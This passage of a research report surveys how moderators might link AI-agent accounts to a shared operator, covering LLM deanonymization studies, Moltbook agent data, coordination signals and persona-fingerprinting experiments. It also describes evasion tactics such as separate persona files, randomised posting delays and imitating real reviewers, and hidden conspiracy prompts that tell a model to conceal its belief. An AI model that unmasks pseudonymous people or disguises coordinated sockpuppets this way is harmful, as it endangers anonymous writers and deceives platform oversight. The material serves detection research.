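Reviewers who rely on AI may be less well known than those who don't, which could explain part of the drop. A second experiment avoids this problem by comparing each text with rewritten versions of itself. The researchers had Gemini 4 Argon paraphrase human-written texts, with instructions to hide the author's style and keep the meaning. Opus 5.5's accuracy on Reddit comments then fell from 17% to 10%. On a set of 398 private reviews, Opus 5.5's and Argon's accuracy both fell from about 41% to about 15%.

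Paraphrasing was less effective at hiding the authors most familiar to a model. Opus 5.5 named the writers of 32 of 34 stories by very familiar authors, and an average of 27.5 after paraphrasing. The researchers didn't test Fable 5.2, the strongest model, on paraphrased texts, so paraphrasing may offer less protection against it.

Someone who uses AI to polish their own posts remains fairly easy to name, because a paraphrase keeps their arguments, examples and interests, which are much of what identifies a writer. When AI writes a whole review, it may supply those too. An operator's AI agent usually writes this way, choosing what to say as well as how to say it, so the operator may be harder to name.

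### Matching accounts with search and candidate lists

A model can recall only people who appear often enough in its training data. Systems that search for matches can also find people missing from that data. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) built such a system around GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. The agent read a news article and listed 20 possible authors. When it used web search and its own knowledge, the list included the right author only 1.2% of the time. When it could search a prepared database of journalists and their articles, the figure rose to 78.1%.

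Lermen and colleagues matched whole accounts in four steps:

1. A language model summarises what each account reveals about its owner.
2. The system converts the summaries into embeddings and finds the most similar candidates.
3. A model compares the shortlist, of 15 or 100 candidates depending on the test, and picks one.
4. The system ranks the proposed matches by confidence, so that whoever runs it can discard the doubtful ones.

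The last step let the researchers measure recall at a fixed precision. In all the tests below, every account had a match among the candidates.

| Accounts to match | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | about 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% |
| Earlier and later halves of a Reddit history | 10,000 | 67.3% | 38.4% |
| Posts in Reddit's main film forum to posts in smaller ones | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% |

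The comparison of shortlisted candidates was crucial. Without it, recall on the LinkedIn task at 99% precision was only 4.4%.

The film test was harder because the system was given only opinions about films, and nearly half the users had mentioned just one film in both places. At 90% precision, the system found 3.1% of the users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned at least ten.

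This approach needs far more text than the single-text test by Desai and colleagues. Each half of a Reddit history contained at least 100 comments. But the approach links accounts whose owners are unknown to the model, which is closer to what a moderator looking for sockpuppets needs.

But it leaves out most of the evidence this kind of moderator could use against AI agents. For the split Reddit histories, the researchers prompted the model to skip sarcasm, profanity and wordiness as too common to help, and to look for lasting facts such as a city, a profession or a pet. An operator can invent all of these facts. The researchers also removed accounts that averaged more than 24 comments a day or had names ending in "bot" or "gpt", so the Reddit results are weak evidence about AI-run accounts.

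### Pseudonymous people and hidden operators

These tools expose people who write under pseudonyms more readily than they identify the operator of an AI account. A person's job, interests and habits show in everything they write, and a model may have learned them from years of earlier posts. An operator's agents can write without revealing any of this about the operator, even if the operator is a prolific writer whose own writing the model can easily recognize.

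In the forty-account example, about 95,000 people write their own posts. If a moderator ran a tool of this kind on every account and it could name 1% of those people, it would unmask about 950 of them and probably still not find the operator. Some of those 950 people would be whistleblowers, activists or survivors of abuse, whose safety can depend on staying anonymous. Data-protection law may restrict such a search, but anyone who can read the posts could also run one.

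Naming an author is cheap. Lermen and colleagues gave a web-searching AI agent summaries of 338 Hacker News accounts, with names, links and other direct identifiers removed. The agent correctly named 226 of the account holders, and 90% of the names it gave were correct. It cost between $1 and $4 per account. These people had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay hidden.

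Defences are limited. Deleting old posts doesn't remove them from models already trained on them. Platforms can restrict bulk downloads, which makes large searches harder but doesn't stop someone from pasting a single comment into a chatbot. Vendors can train their models to refuse, but how often a model refuses depends partly on the product. Desai and colleagues got no answer from Fable 5.2 for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments when they used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but for only 14 when they called the model directly.

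A model that recognises people can also imitate them, so it may attribute an AI-written post to an innocent person. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a username and a community and had it write two comments in that user's style, then asked it who had written each one. It named the imitated user at least once for 45% of the 166 users it rated as familiar and could identify from real comments. It never did so for the 149 users it neither knew nor could identify. Since the same model wrote and judged the imitations, the experiment doesn't show that they would fool a different model or a human reader. But a moderator who relied on Opus 5.5 alone could blame a well-known user for posts that somebody else's agent had written.

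## Moltbook: recognising agents, and finding those with the same owner

Moltbook is a social network modelled on Reddit that, in principle, lets only AI agents post. It opened in late January 2026, and several research groups have since studied its public posts. They found that individual agents are easier to recognise by their writing than people on Reddit are. Finding agents that share an owner is much harder, even though almost every profile links to an owner's account on X.

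### How an agent joins Moltbook

Agents on Moltbook typically run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that stays active on the owner's computer and calls a language model. To register an agent, the owner points it to an instruction file on Moltbook's website, and the agent signs itself up with a single automated request. The owner then confirms an email address and claims the agent in a post on X, which links the agent's profile to the owner's X account. The owner is normally also the operator, though the claim doesn't prove this.

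The owner influences the agent's writing mainly through a persona file called SOUL.md, which sets the agent's tone, interests and limits. Other files hold its memory and recurring tasks. 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of security risks on the site, describes the agents as closer to directed personas than to independent actors.

Moltbook also influences what agents do through a checklist that each agent regularly downloads from the site and follows, for example by reading the feed and deciding whether to comment. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compared 41 archived versions of the site's instruction files with the agents' behaviour. On 8 February, a new rule limited agents to 3 posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours, and average first-day activity fell by 88%. Around 1 March, a new checklist included an instruction not to post just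 because some time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%.

Agents with unrelated owners can therefore behave alike and use similar wording because they follow the same instructions. Li (2026) notes in *The Moltbook Illusion* that the site suggested topics such as "share something you helped your human with today". In the first days, 17.2% of posts and comments used phrases like "my human". Two agents that both write this way may have nothing else in common.

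Most of the research covers the site's first weeks. Activity peaked at 33,790 agents on 11 February, and *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (Cha and Kim, 2026) counted only 3,479 accounts posting during 15 days of April and May. Zerhoudi and colleagues mention investor interest from Meta. The last rule change they record is the new checklist in early March, and the rules may have changed since.

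### Recognising an agent from its posts

*Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compared Moltbook with Reddit over the two weeks from 27 January. It covered five communities that exist under the same name on both sites: consciousness, philosophy, technology, trading, and "offmychest", where people share personal troubles. The data contained 73,899 posts and comments by 5,042 Moltbook agents, and 189,838 by 81,083 Reddit users.

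They then trained a classifier to choose the author of a text from 50 candidates, so random guessing would be right 2% of the time. The main version used word counts, with more weight on words that are rare in other texts. They divided each site's texts into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part.

Agents post more than people, so the classifier had more text to learn from on Moltbook. The researchers therefore repeated the test with the same number of texts from every author. They also tried a version that ignored vocabulary and used eight features of style: word length, sentence length, post length, variety of words, and the rates of questions, exclamations, hedges such as "perhaps" and expressions of certainty.

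| Features | Texts per author | Accuracy on Moltbook | Accuracy on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | All | 89.6% | 45.8% |
| Words | 50 | 87.3% | 44.9% |
| Words | 25 | 82.3% | 37.3% |
| Words | 10 | 80.0% | 30.4% |
| Eight style features | All | 48.6% | 14.7% |
| Eight style features | 10 | 43.8% | 12.8% |

The appendix gives slightly different figures for words with ten texts each, 75.2% and 33.4%, but in both sets of figures the agents were recognised more than twice as often.

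One likely cause is that an agent rereads the same configured instructions for each post, while a person may write two words one day and a long story the next. Post length varied 36% less for agents than for Reddit users, and sentence length varied 30% less. The other style features varied about as much for agents as for people.

Another likely cause is that a few agents have very unusual styles. When the researchers plotted authors by style, most agents formed a dense cluster and a minority lay far outside it. Reddit users were spread more evenly. The capped tests used only very active authors, and if many of the unusual agents were among them, the results overstate how well the method would separate ordinary agents.

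Repeated text may help the classifier too. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) found that 51.2% of comments on the site were exact duplicates, including one text that appeared 10,637 times. If copies of a text are in both the training and the test data, recognising its author is trivial. Goyal and colleagues don't report removing duplicates.

Subject matter also explains part of the result. An agent whose persona is a trader will keep using trading vocabulary, and a classifier based on words can learn that. Accuracy fell sharply when the classifier used only the eight style features, although eight numbers also carry much less information about style than thousands of words do. The gap between the two sites was still 34 percentage points, so subject matter can't explain the whole result.

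Goyal and colleagues didn't know which models or prompts the agents used. Some of the 50 agents probably ran on different models, which have recognisable styles. Separating the persona's effect from the model's requires controlled experiments in which researchers assign the personas.

Some evidence suggests that agents keep the same vocabulary when they change the subject. About a third of agents (33.8%) posted in at least two of the five communities, compared with 0.5% of Reddit users. A classifier correctly identified the community a text came from 60.3% of the time on Moltbook and 74.1% on Reddit. Without the agents that posted in more than one community, its accuracy on Moltbook rose to 80.2%. Those agents had apparently made the communities harder to tell apart by using the same language in each. However, the researchers didn't test whether a classifier trained on an agent's posts in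 one community could recognise that agent in another.

Li, by contrast, compared embeddings of whole posts, found that an agent's posts differed greatly from one another, and concluded that agents lacked consistent signatures of topic or style. The two findings are compatible if the embeddings mostly reflect what a post is about. If an agent discussed many subjects in the same format, its embeddings would vary widely between posts, but a classifier could still recognise it easily.

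### Recognising one account and linking two

High accuracy in this test doesn't mean that the classifier could find two accounts with the same operator. It learns from labelled samples of each account and then assigns further texts to those accounts. If one operator ran two of the 50 accounts, training would reward the classifier for telling them apart.

Agents with consistent styles may even be harder to link to a common owner. If the operator gives each account its own persona file, each account has a steady style that makes it easy to recognise again, but the styles differ between accounts. The accounts may then share only the stylistic traits of their model.

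If an operator uses one persona file for both accounts, the classifier should often mistake one account for the other. A moderator could treat frequent confusion as a sign that the accounts share a configuration. Goyal and colleagues don't report which agents their classifier confused, and they say they don't aim to identify agents or their operators.

In the forty-account example, a classifier trained on a banned account's hotel reviews might recognise a replacement account with the same persona file. It wouldn't identify the other 39 accounts unless they also had the same configuration.

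### Names, copied text and posting times

Zhang and colleagues looked for common control more directly, using nine days of data from 27,270 agents. Their simple coordination detector uses four signals to look for accounts whose content or timing is too similar to be independent.

| Signal | What Zhang and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Different accounts publish identical text | 4,300 repeated texts, with 20,211 copies |
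| Two accounts are active in the same ten-minute periods | 160 pairs with an overlap above 0.5 |
| Account names differ only in the number at the end | 301 groups, 15 of them with at least ten names |
| An account replies to itself | 1,183 accounts |

The overlap in activity is the Jaccard similarity:

overlap = periods in which both accounts were active ÷ periods in which at least one was active.

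The highest overlap was between VoiceOfContext and FaithfulWitness, which were both active in 61 of 64 periods, or 0.953.

In total, 3,734 agents (13.7%) showed at least one signal. The evidence doesn't support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that nearly one in seven agents belonged to a coordinated campaign, because one of the signals, an account replying to itself, doesn't link that account to any other. If none of the 1,183 self-replying agents showed another signal, excluding them would leave only 2,551 agents (9.4%).

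The other signals can also have innocent explanations. The largest set of copies was a command for creating units of a cryptocurrency token called CLAW, which 136 accounts posted 2,411 times. One operator may have controlled all of these accounts, but the command has a fixed format, so unrelated people who wanted the token would have posted the same text. Two agents that run on the same default schedule could also be active in the same periods. Zhang and colleagues had no confirmed cases of shared ownership, so they could not measure a false-positive rate.

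Several signals together are stronger evidence than one. Twenty agents showed at least three, including members of FloClaw and xmolt, two families of similarly named accounts. The researchers acknowledge that their method may miss more sophisticated operations.

The number of agents in naming groups depends heavily on the grouping rule. Li removed trailing numbers and common endings such as "bot" and "ai" from 22,020 names, then grouped agents wherever at least three had the same remaining name. This put 6,823 agents, or 31%, into 1,448 groups. The largest, coalition_node, had 167 members, and a single operator probably registered most or all of them. But another group contained 125 agents with the base name "Gpt", which many unrelated people might choose. An operator can also hide sockpuppets from this method by giving them unrelated names.

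Li also used posting times to look for accounts under shared control. Four accounts, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone, wrote 32.4% of the 405,707 comments in the first part of the dataset. At least two of them commented on each of 877 posts. The median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, and about three-quarters of the gaps were under a minute. Of the comments with a usable time, 99.8% came on 5 February. Li concludes that one operator ran a script that went through the posts and commented from each account in turn.

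Short gaps are weaker evidence on Moltbook than they would be on Reddit, because agents reply quickly. Zhang and colleagues found that the median first comment arrived 16 seconds after the post, so independent agents that reply to every new post would also comment within seconds of each other. Li doesn't report the gaps between unrelated busy accounts, which would show how unusual 12 seconds is.

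Other details support Li's conclusion. The four accounts took about 12 minutes on average to respond to a post, so speed alone doesn't easily explain why their comments came so close together. Their burst of activity on one day also suggests a common plan. Three of them had also written some of the site's highest-scoring posts, all about AI agents freeing themselves from human control.

The text of the comments did not clearly link the four accounts. Li measured the similarity of comment embeddings, where 1 is the highest possible score. Pairs of comments by the same account averaged 0.157 for the four accounts and 0.258 for a random sample of other commenters. Pairs from two different accounts among the four averaged 0.160. Li says this variety is evidence against a single operator, unless the operator deliberately used varied prompts.

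These scores could also fit a single operator. If one program wrote for all four accounts, comments from different accounts should resemble each other about as much as comments from the same account, and they did. But unrelated accounts might show the same pattern, and Li gives no figure for them.

Posting times are easy to disguise. The 12-second pattern disappeared after 5 February. Li found that the accounts had switched to posting in batches, less than a second apart, before they stopped. An operator could hide the connection better by adding a random delay of several hours to each account. In the forty-account example, a moderator couldn't compare gaps between the hotel reviewers and the planning commenters, because the two groups never comment on the same page.

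Names, text and timing sometimes all suggest that accounts share an owner. On 31 January, two accounts called Hackerclaw and thehackerman published 7,179 posts in two campaigns, including 4,999 in a single minute. Both accounts took part in both campaigns, and the posts within each campaign were nearly identical. 10a Labs considers it likely that one operator controlled both accounts. Stylometry would add little here because the copying is obvious.

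### How many people owned the agents

Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 X accounts linked to agent profiles. All but eight had claimed exactly one agent, and the researchers conclude that Moltbook had no bot farms or operators with several coordinated agents.

Li cites a very different count by the security company Wiz, whose researchers discovered in January that anyone could read Moltbook's database. Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts behind 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 agents per account.

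Both counts could be accurate. The site said it had 1.5 million agents, but Moltbook didn't limit how fast a script could register new ones, so the total could include many that never posted and that nobody claimed on X. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 108,490 profiles, almost all of them linked to an X account. If 17,000 people had each registered 88 agents but claimed only one, there would be 88 agents per owner in the database but only one per owner among the claimed agents.

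Wiz also examined the database earlier, within days of the launch, whereas the other dataset runs until 9 March. That dataset contains about six times as many X accounts as Wiz counted human owners, so many of the claims probably came after Wiz's examination.

Most importantly, each X account counts as a separate owner in the data, so a person who opened forty X accounts to claim forty agents would appear as forty owners with one agent each. If Moltbook allowed each X account to claim only one agent, the one-to-one ratio would simply reflect that rule.

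Many of the claiming accounts showed little sign of a person behind them. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 71.1% had a default picture and no biography, and at least half had no followers. Li found that 6.7% of a smaller set of 18,651 owner accounts had handles made of five letters and eight digits, a pattern typical of automatic registration. Some blank accounts may belong to people who joined X only to try Moltbook, so these figures can't show how many owners were fake.

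Still, the conclusion that Moltbook had no bot farms is hard to reconcile with the 167 coalition_node agents or with the Hackerclaw campaigns. Researchers could test it directly by looking up which X accounts claimed the coalition_node agents and when those accounts were opened, but none of these studies reports doing so.

The owners' writing is not much help in identifying them either. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared the words in owners' X profiles with those in their agents' descriptions and found an average overlap of only 1.9%. This is unsurprising, since two short descriptions rarely share many words. In 10.8% of cases, the agent's name resembled the owner's handle, which is a better clue, but an owner can easily avoid it by choosing a different name.

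### The claim post as a disclosure scheme

The claim post works reasonably well for honest owners. It takes them little effort and gives almost every profile a public contact. If an agent causes harm and its owner used an established X account, the victim can start with that account. If an owner uses the same X account for several agents, the claim posts also link those agents to one owner without relying on writing style.

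But the claim procedure doesn't verify who the owner is or how many other agents they run. Confirming an email address and publishing a post shows only that someone controls the email and posting accounts, and a sockpuppet operator can repeat the procedure with new accounts. The model vendor's customer records could reveal that the agents have a common operator, but the procedure doesn't use those records.

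The claim also doesn't show who controls the agent later. Anyone with an agent's API key, the password its software uses, can post in its name. The open database exposed about 1.5 million of these keys, and Li cites an investigation by the news site 404 Media that found people could post as any agent. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and reset the keys. Even without a breach, an owner can give the key to someone else, and the original claim stays in place. In Li's full dataset, 39% of comments had no author name, so readers had no owner to look up.

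A claim also doesn't prove that AI writes the agent's posts. In early February, Moltbook introduced a test that agents must pass before posting. 10a Labs found that people could solve it by hand or with a language model, then post through the site's programming interface. Cha and Kim say they could not verify that all the accounts they studied were non-human.

Li tried to identify human involvement from the timing of posts. An agent following its schedule should post at regular intervals, and a person's prompts should make them irregular. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed 15.3% as autonomous and 54.8% as influenced by people, with the rest unclear. But automation can also produce irregular timing. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted posts and comments together and found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents still running near the end of their data. These agents'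 median intervals were under four minutes, because they worked in rapid bursts followed by pauses.

Goyal and colleagues trained a classifier that told Moltbook texts from Reddit texts with 95.2% accuracy, and with at least 89% accuracy on communities left out of its training. However, the training treated every Moltbook text as AI-written and every Reddit text as human, although people can post on Moltbook and some Reddit users post AI text. The researchers therefore describe the classifier as a way to distinguish the two sites in the communities studied, not as a general AI detector.

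If the platform in the forty-account example adopted Moltbook's scheme, the operator could claim each agent from a separate X account. The claims would correctly disclose that the accounts were AI agents, but would also make the hotel reviews and planning comments look more independent than they were.

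## Experiments on one model writing as many people

In a controlled experiment, unlike on Moltbook, researchers can keep the model fixed, change only the persona or prompt, and measure how the text changes. Such experiments indicate that much of a model's style stays the same when its persona changes. They also provide some evidence that texts written with the same configuration resemble each other, but the best results may depend on the texts sharing a subject or require questioning the system directly.

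### What stays the same when the persona changes

*LLMpedia* includes a comparison of encyclopedia articles that GPT-5 mini and Llama 3.3 70B wrote under three personas: conservative, left-leaning and scientifically neutral. The researchers counted 100 function words in each article and calculated the cosine similarity between two articles' counts, a and b:

similarity = Σ a(i)b(i) ÷ (√Σ a(i)² × √Σ b(i)²).

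The similarity score is 1 if both articles use the words in the same proportions and 0 if they share none of them. When one model covered the same subject under two personas, the average similarity was 0.96 to 0.98. The phrasing changed much more, with only 4% to 17% of the three-word sequences in a pair of articles appearing in both.

The high similarity is weaker evidence of a model's signature than it looks, because the researchers compared only texts by the same model. Very common words such as "the" and "of" dominate the calculation, so articles by two different models might score almost as high. The personas also specified a political outlook more than a writing style.

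In *PERSONALBENCH*, Sawant (2026) also compared texts by different models. Qwen 3 and GLM-4 wrote blog posts, mostly with instructions to imitate a particular blogger. Sawant measured the posts' similarity with LUAR, the style-embedding system trained on Reddit.

| Texts compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Real posts by the same blogger | 0.756 |
| Real posts by different bloggers | 0.626 |
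| Qwen's texts for the same blogger | 0.932 |
| Qwen's texts for different bloggers | 0.858 |
| Qwen's texts and GLM's texts | 0.753 |

Qwen's texts resembled each other more than they resembled GLM's, which supports linking texts to the model that wrote them. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (Dietrich, 2026) provides further support, since a classifier recognised the model family behind political analyses with an F1 score of 0.978, even though every model had the same assigned role.

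The table also shows why thresholds based on human writing are risky. Qwen's texts for different bloggers were more alike than real posts by a single blogger. A moderator who chose LUAR's threshold using human accounts would therefore tend to link unrelated customers of the same model. Even texts by the two different models were about as similar as one person's posts.

### How distinct assigned personas become

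Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026) tested how well models keep their personas distinct in *Back in Style*. Each model played eight customer personas, including an anxious inquirer, a frustrated complainer and a busy multitasker. Each persona went through the same five scenarios with each of five automated customer-service agents.

The researchers wrote every persona in two ways. One version described the customer with adjectives, motivations and example phrases. The other set a level, from none to high, for habits such as hedging, politeness, capital letters and internet abbreviations, and included rules against sounding like an AI assistant.

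They then compared the customer's side of each conversation with that of every other conversation, using the frequencies of two- to four-character sequences. The table gives the ROC-AUC for distinguishing pairs of conversations with the same persona from pairs with different personas.

| Model | Described persona | Specified style |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
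| GPT-5 mini | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high reasoning | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, low reasoning | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.42 | 0.41 |

With described personas, most models scored near or below 0.5. Specifying the style made a clear difference for the Claude and GPT models but almost none for Google's Gemini and Gemma models. A more capable model wasn't always better at this, since Haiku 4.5 scored higher than Sonnet 5. Even Opus 5's score of 0.67 means about one comparison in three gave the wrong result.

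The experiment's design probably explains the scores below 0.5. Two conversations with the same persona always covered different scenarios, while a fifth of the pairs with different personas shared a scenario. Shared vocabulary would make those pairs look more alike, so the scores probably understate how much the personas' styles differed.

Short conversations also made the task harder. Across the five agents, average conversation length correlated with the score with specified styles at 0.79. This is only a pilot study, and an account with sixty reviews would offer much more text to compare.

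The anxious inquirer and a customer afraid of technology, who had many visible habits, were the easiest personas to recognise. Recognition stayed at chance level for the busy multitasker and a technical expert, whose styles consisted mainly of avoiding such habits. A chatty customer and a rambling storyteller became hard to tell apart with every model except Haiku 4.5.

The rules against sounding like an assistant produced much of the improvement. In a separate test with GPT-5 mini, the specified styles scored 0.65 with the rules and 0.52 without them, compared with 0.45 for described personas. Konnelly and colleagues conclude that the model returns to its usual helpful voice without such rules.

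If an operator gives each account only a name and a personality, the accounts will therefore probably have writing styles similar to each other, but also to those of other customers' accounts on the same model.

The much better results on Moltbook are compatible with this, because agents there may have differed in model and topic as well as persona, and the classifier had labelled samples from each agent.

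### Recognising texts with a shared configuration

Sawant's experiment also comes close to testing a configuration-level link from text alone. Qwen wrote five posts for each of 50 bloggers under each of four conditions: with no information about the blogger, with five sample posts, with a written profile of the blogger's style, and with sample posts plus word statistics and contrasting examples from other bloggers. LUAR distinguished pairs of texts for the same blogger from pairs for different bloggers with a ROC-AUC of 0.918.

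Subject matter may explain much of this result. Qwen worked from neutral summaries of each blogger's posts and used the same five for that blogger under all four conditions, so the texts shared topics as well as a target style. Their prompts also were not identical, so the experiment only approximates a comparison of configurations.

A stricter test would give every persona the same topics, as Konnelly and colleagues did. Their scores were much lower, though they also had less text per comparison and used a simpler measure of style. The accuracy of a configuration-level link based on style alone probably lies between the two results and would depend on the model and the amount of text.

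### Comparing two systems by questioning them

Someone who can question both systems doesn't have to rely on the texts they happen to publish. In 2025, Levin and colleagues developed a test called Prompt Detective to check whether another service uses a company's system prompt. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, describe how it works:

1. The investigator puts the same questions to both systems and collects several answers to each question.
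2. The investigator computes an embedding of every answer.
3. The investigator averages the embeddings for each system and calculates the cosine similarity between the two averages.
4. For each question, a program mixes the answers from both systems, splits them at random into two equal groups, and recalculates the similarity of the averages. It repeats this many times.
5. The p-value is the share of random splits whose similarity is as low as the real one or lower. If it is below a chosen limit, usually 0.05, the investigator concludes that the prompts differ.

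This is a permutation test. If both systems have the same prompt, it shouldn't matter which one gave an answer, so the real grouping should look like any random one. Shuffling answers only within each question keeps differences between questions from affecting the result.

Suppose one system always answers formally and the other casually, and the embedding is (1, 0) for every formal answer and (0, 1) for every casual one. With one question and three answers from each system, the averages have a similarity of 0. There are 20 ways to split the six answers into two groups of three. Two of them separate the formal answers from the casual ones completely, which gives a similarity of 0, and the other 18 give 0.8. The p-value is 2 ÷ 20, or 0.1, which is too high to conclude anything. With a second question there are 400 splits, and still only two give a similarity of 0, so the p-value falls to 0.005.

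Kröger and Barkett used the test to detect whether somebody had changed a model's system prompt to promote an ideology. They typically added a sentence or two that gave the model a religious belief or a belief in a conspiracy theory. The conspiracy prompts told the model not to mention the belief, and the questions were about politics in general.

On each of three models, the test detected 73 to 76 of 77 religious changes and 61 or 62 of 62 conspiracy changes. It raised at most one false alarm per model in each experiment, out of 23 unchanged prompts in the religious experiment and 38 in the conspiracy experiment. In another experiment, based on the much longer system prompt of xAI's Grok 4, the test detected all 37 changes and raised no false alarms in 13 unchanged cases.

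A hidden persona can therefore leave a detectable trace even when the answers don't mention it. But the test is poorly suited to linking accounts, because it can establish only that two prompts differ. A high p-value may mean that the prompts are the same or that the investigator collected too few answers. An operator who gave each of forty accounts its own name and backstory would have forty different prompts, and detecting the differences between them would not show who wrote them.

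In *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (August 2026), Chen, Gao and colleagues looked for similarity instead. They used four models and eight tasks. For each task, they wrote an original prompt, a paraphrase that stood in for a stolen copy, and an unrelated prompt from the same field.

To find out how much the prompt matters, they calculated how much of the variation in the similarity of outputs was due to the choice of prompt:

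η² = variation between prompts ÷ total variation.

The share averaged 24.4% over seven tasks. The average excludes an eighth task, on legal contracts, because a loading error had supplied the wrong texts. The share ranged from 1.7% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, to 42.9% on GSM8K, a set of maths problems. Many MMLU questions have one standard answer whatever the prompt, while a model can set out a maths solution in many ways. The prompts often asked for different work, such as a diagnosis or a check for drug interactions, so personas that differ only in tone might have a smaller effect.

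To test a suspected copy, Chen and colleagues asked each question three times and averaged the embeddings of the answers. They then calculated, for each question,

gap = similarity(original, suspect) − similarity(original, unrelated).

A positive gap means the suspect's answers are closer to the original's than the unrelated prompt's are. These gaps distinguished copies from unrelated prompts with an average ROC-AUC of 0.876 when both systems used the same model, and 0.725 when they used different models. Some comparisons between models failed when answers were shorter than about 50 tokens, and many social-media comments are that short.

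For copies, 78.6% of the gaps were positive. Chen and colleagues therefore propose asking 25 questions and declaring a match if most of the gaps are positive. They estimate that this rule would detect more than 99.9% of copies, but it could also produce many false positives. They expect the average gap for an unrelated prompt to be about zero. If positive and negative gaps were equally common for such prompts, the rule would wrongly declare a match about half the time.

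Both tests also require the investigator to ask each system the same question several times, each time in a fresh conversation with no other text to influence the answer. A platform that reads public posts has only one reply from the agent in each thread, written after the agent has read other people's comments and perhaps its own memory. A moderator could post questions to a suspicious account, but the agent might ignore them or remember its earlier answers, and its operator might notice.

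Chen and colleagues call their method a tool for verification, not discovery, and recommend it only where there is already a reason for suspicion. That recommendation does not cover a moderator searching 100,000 accounts to find suspicious ones.

### Imitating a named person

An operator could try to make accounts look unrelated by having the model imitate a different real person for each one. Two studies from 2026 tested whether such imitations pass authorship verification.

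In the March study, *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, GPT-4o rewrote texts to match samples of real people's emails, text messages or tweets. The researchers tried four kinds of prompt, from a single sentence to detailed multi-stage instructions. Six verification methods mostly rejected the imitations, although one of them, AdHominem, was often undecided. No prompt was consistently better than the others.

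LUAR and another learned system, STAR, rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by the wrong person. This is probably because GPT-4o used a more varied vocabulary than the people it was imitating, who tended to repeat their favourite words, so the systems may have been detecting AI writing as well as comparing authors. The experiment's main weakness is that GPT-4o rewrote the same source text for every target in each of the three genres, so the results may depend partly on those texts.

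The November study, *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested six newer models on 100 Amazon reviewers. Each model read three reviews by one person and wrote a new one about a different type of product. The researchers counted an imitation as successful if its LUAR distance from the real reviews was below 0.2648, the threshold that best separated same-author from different-author pairs of human reviews.

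Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded.

Gemini led, but it copied heavily from the sample reviews. The researchers found 743 exact sentence matches between its imitations and the samples when the prompt was simple, and 690 when the prompt warned against copying. They found only 58 when they compared each reviewer's own reviews with each other. A moderator could detect this kind of imitation with an ordinary text search.

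In both studies, then, models seldom passed as a particular person without copying. The November result may overstate their success, because the researchers selected reviewers with unusually consistent styles, who proved easier to imitate. But both studies may understate how well models can imitate people, because stronger models have since appeared and neither study tested a model trained on one person's writing. A different judge may also be easier to fool. Desai and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 attributed some of its own imitations to the Reddit users it was imitating.

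A model that fails to imitate a person's style may still hide which accounts belong together. Sawant found that the generated posts were slightly closer to the intended blogger than to other bloggers, with LUAR similarities of 0.497 and 0.459. Both figures were well below the 0.626 between two unrelated bloggers, so the posts remained recognisably different from human writing. Other customers' posts written with the same model would also differ from human writing, so this difference may not show which accounts one customer runs.

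Text altered to avoid AI detectors can also keep a recognisable style, according to *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2026).

### Applying the results to the forty accounts

If the operator gave all twenty hotel reviewers one persona file and all twenty planning commenters another, the different personas probably wouldn't hide the shared model. A moderator could therefore link the two groups by model, but that link would also include the model's 5,000 other users.

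Linking accounts at the configuration level could at best join the hotel reviewers to each other and the planning commenters to each other, giving 380 true pairs among the 12.7 million pairs of accounts on the model. If a method reached Sawant's ROC-AUC of 0.918, and the scores for true and false pairs followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that found half the true pairs would also flag about 2.5% of the false pairs. The moderator would get 190 true pairs and about 310,000 false ones.

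The same method, applied to a short list of 200 accounts run on the model, including all forty, would find 190 true pairs and flag about 480 false ones. More than a quarter of the flagged pairs would share a persona file, which is enough to guide an investigation but not enough to justify suspending anybody. The real share could be lower, because hotel reviews cover similar topics regardless of who runs the accounts.

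If every account has its own persona file, there is no shared file to find. The accounts might still share other settings, but none of these experiments tested for that. Levin and colleagues' prompt-matching test could at most confirm that the prompts differ. Chen and colleagues' method could compare the accounts only if the moderator could question them privately.

If the accounts imitate real reviewers, a verifier could help show that those reviewers didn't write the posts, but not who did. Copied sentences might be more useful for linking accounts. Two accounts that reuse sentences from the same obscure review may have the same sample texts in their prompts. That would support a configuration-level link, although unrelated operators can also copy the same public review.

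None of the experiments could show that writing style linked texts to a common operator, because the researchers ran all the personas and prompts themselves and had no texts from unrelated operators using the same configuration.

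## TeleTwin: detecting AI-written campaigns whose members are known

A moderator who can't link accounts by writing style can instead use a coordination detector, which looks for accounts that spread the same message. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that groups of AI agents could escape such detectors.

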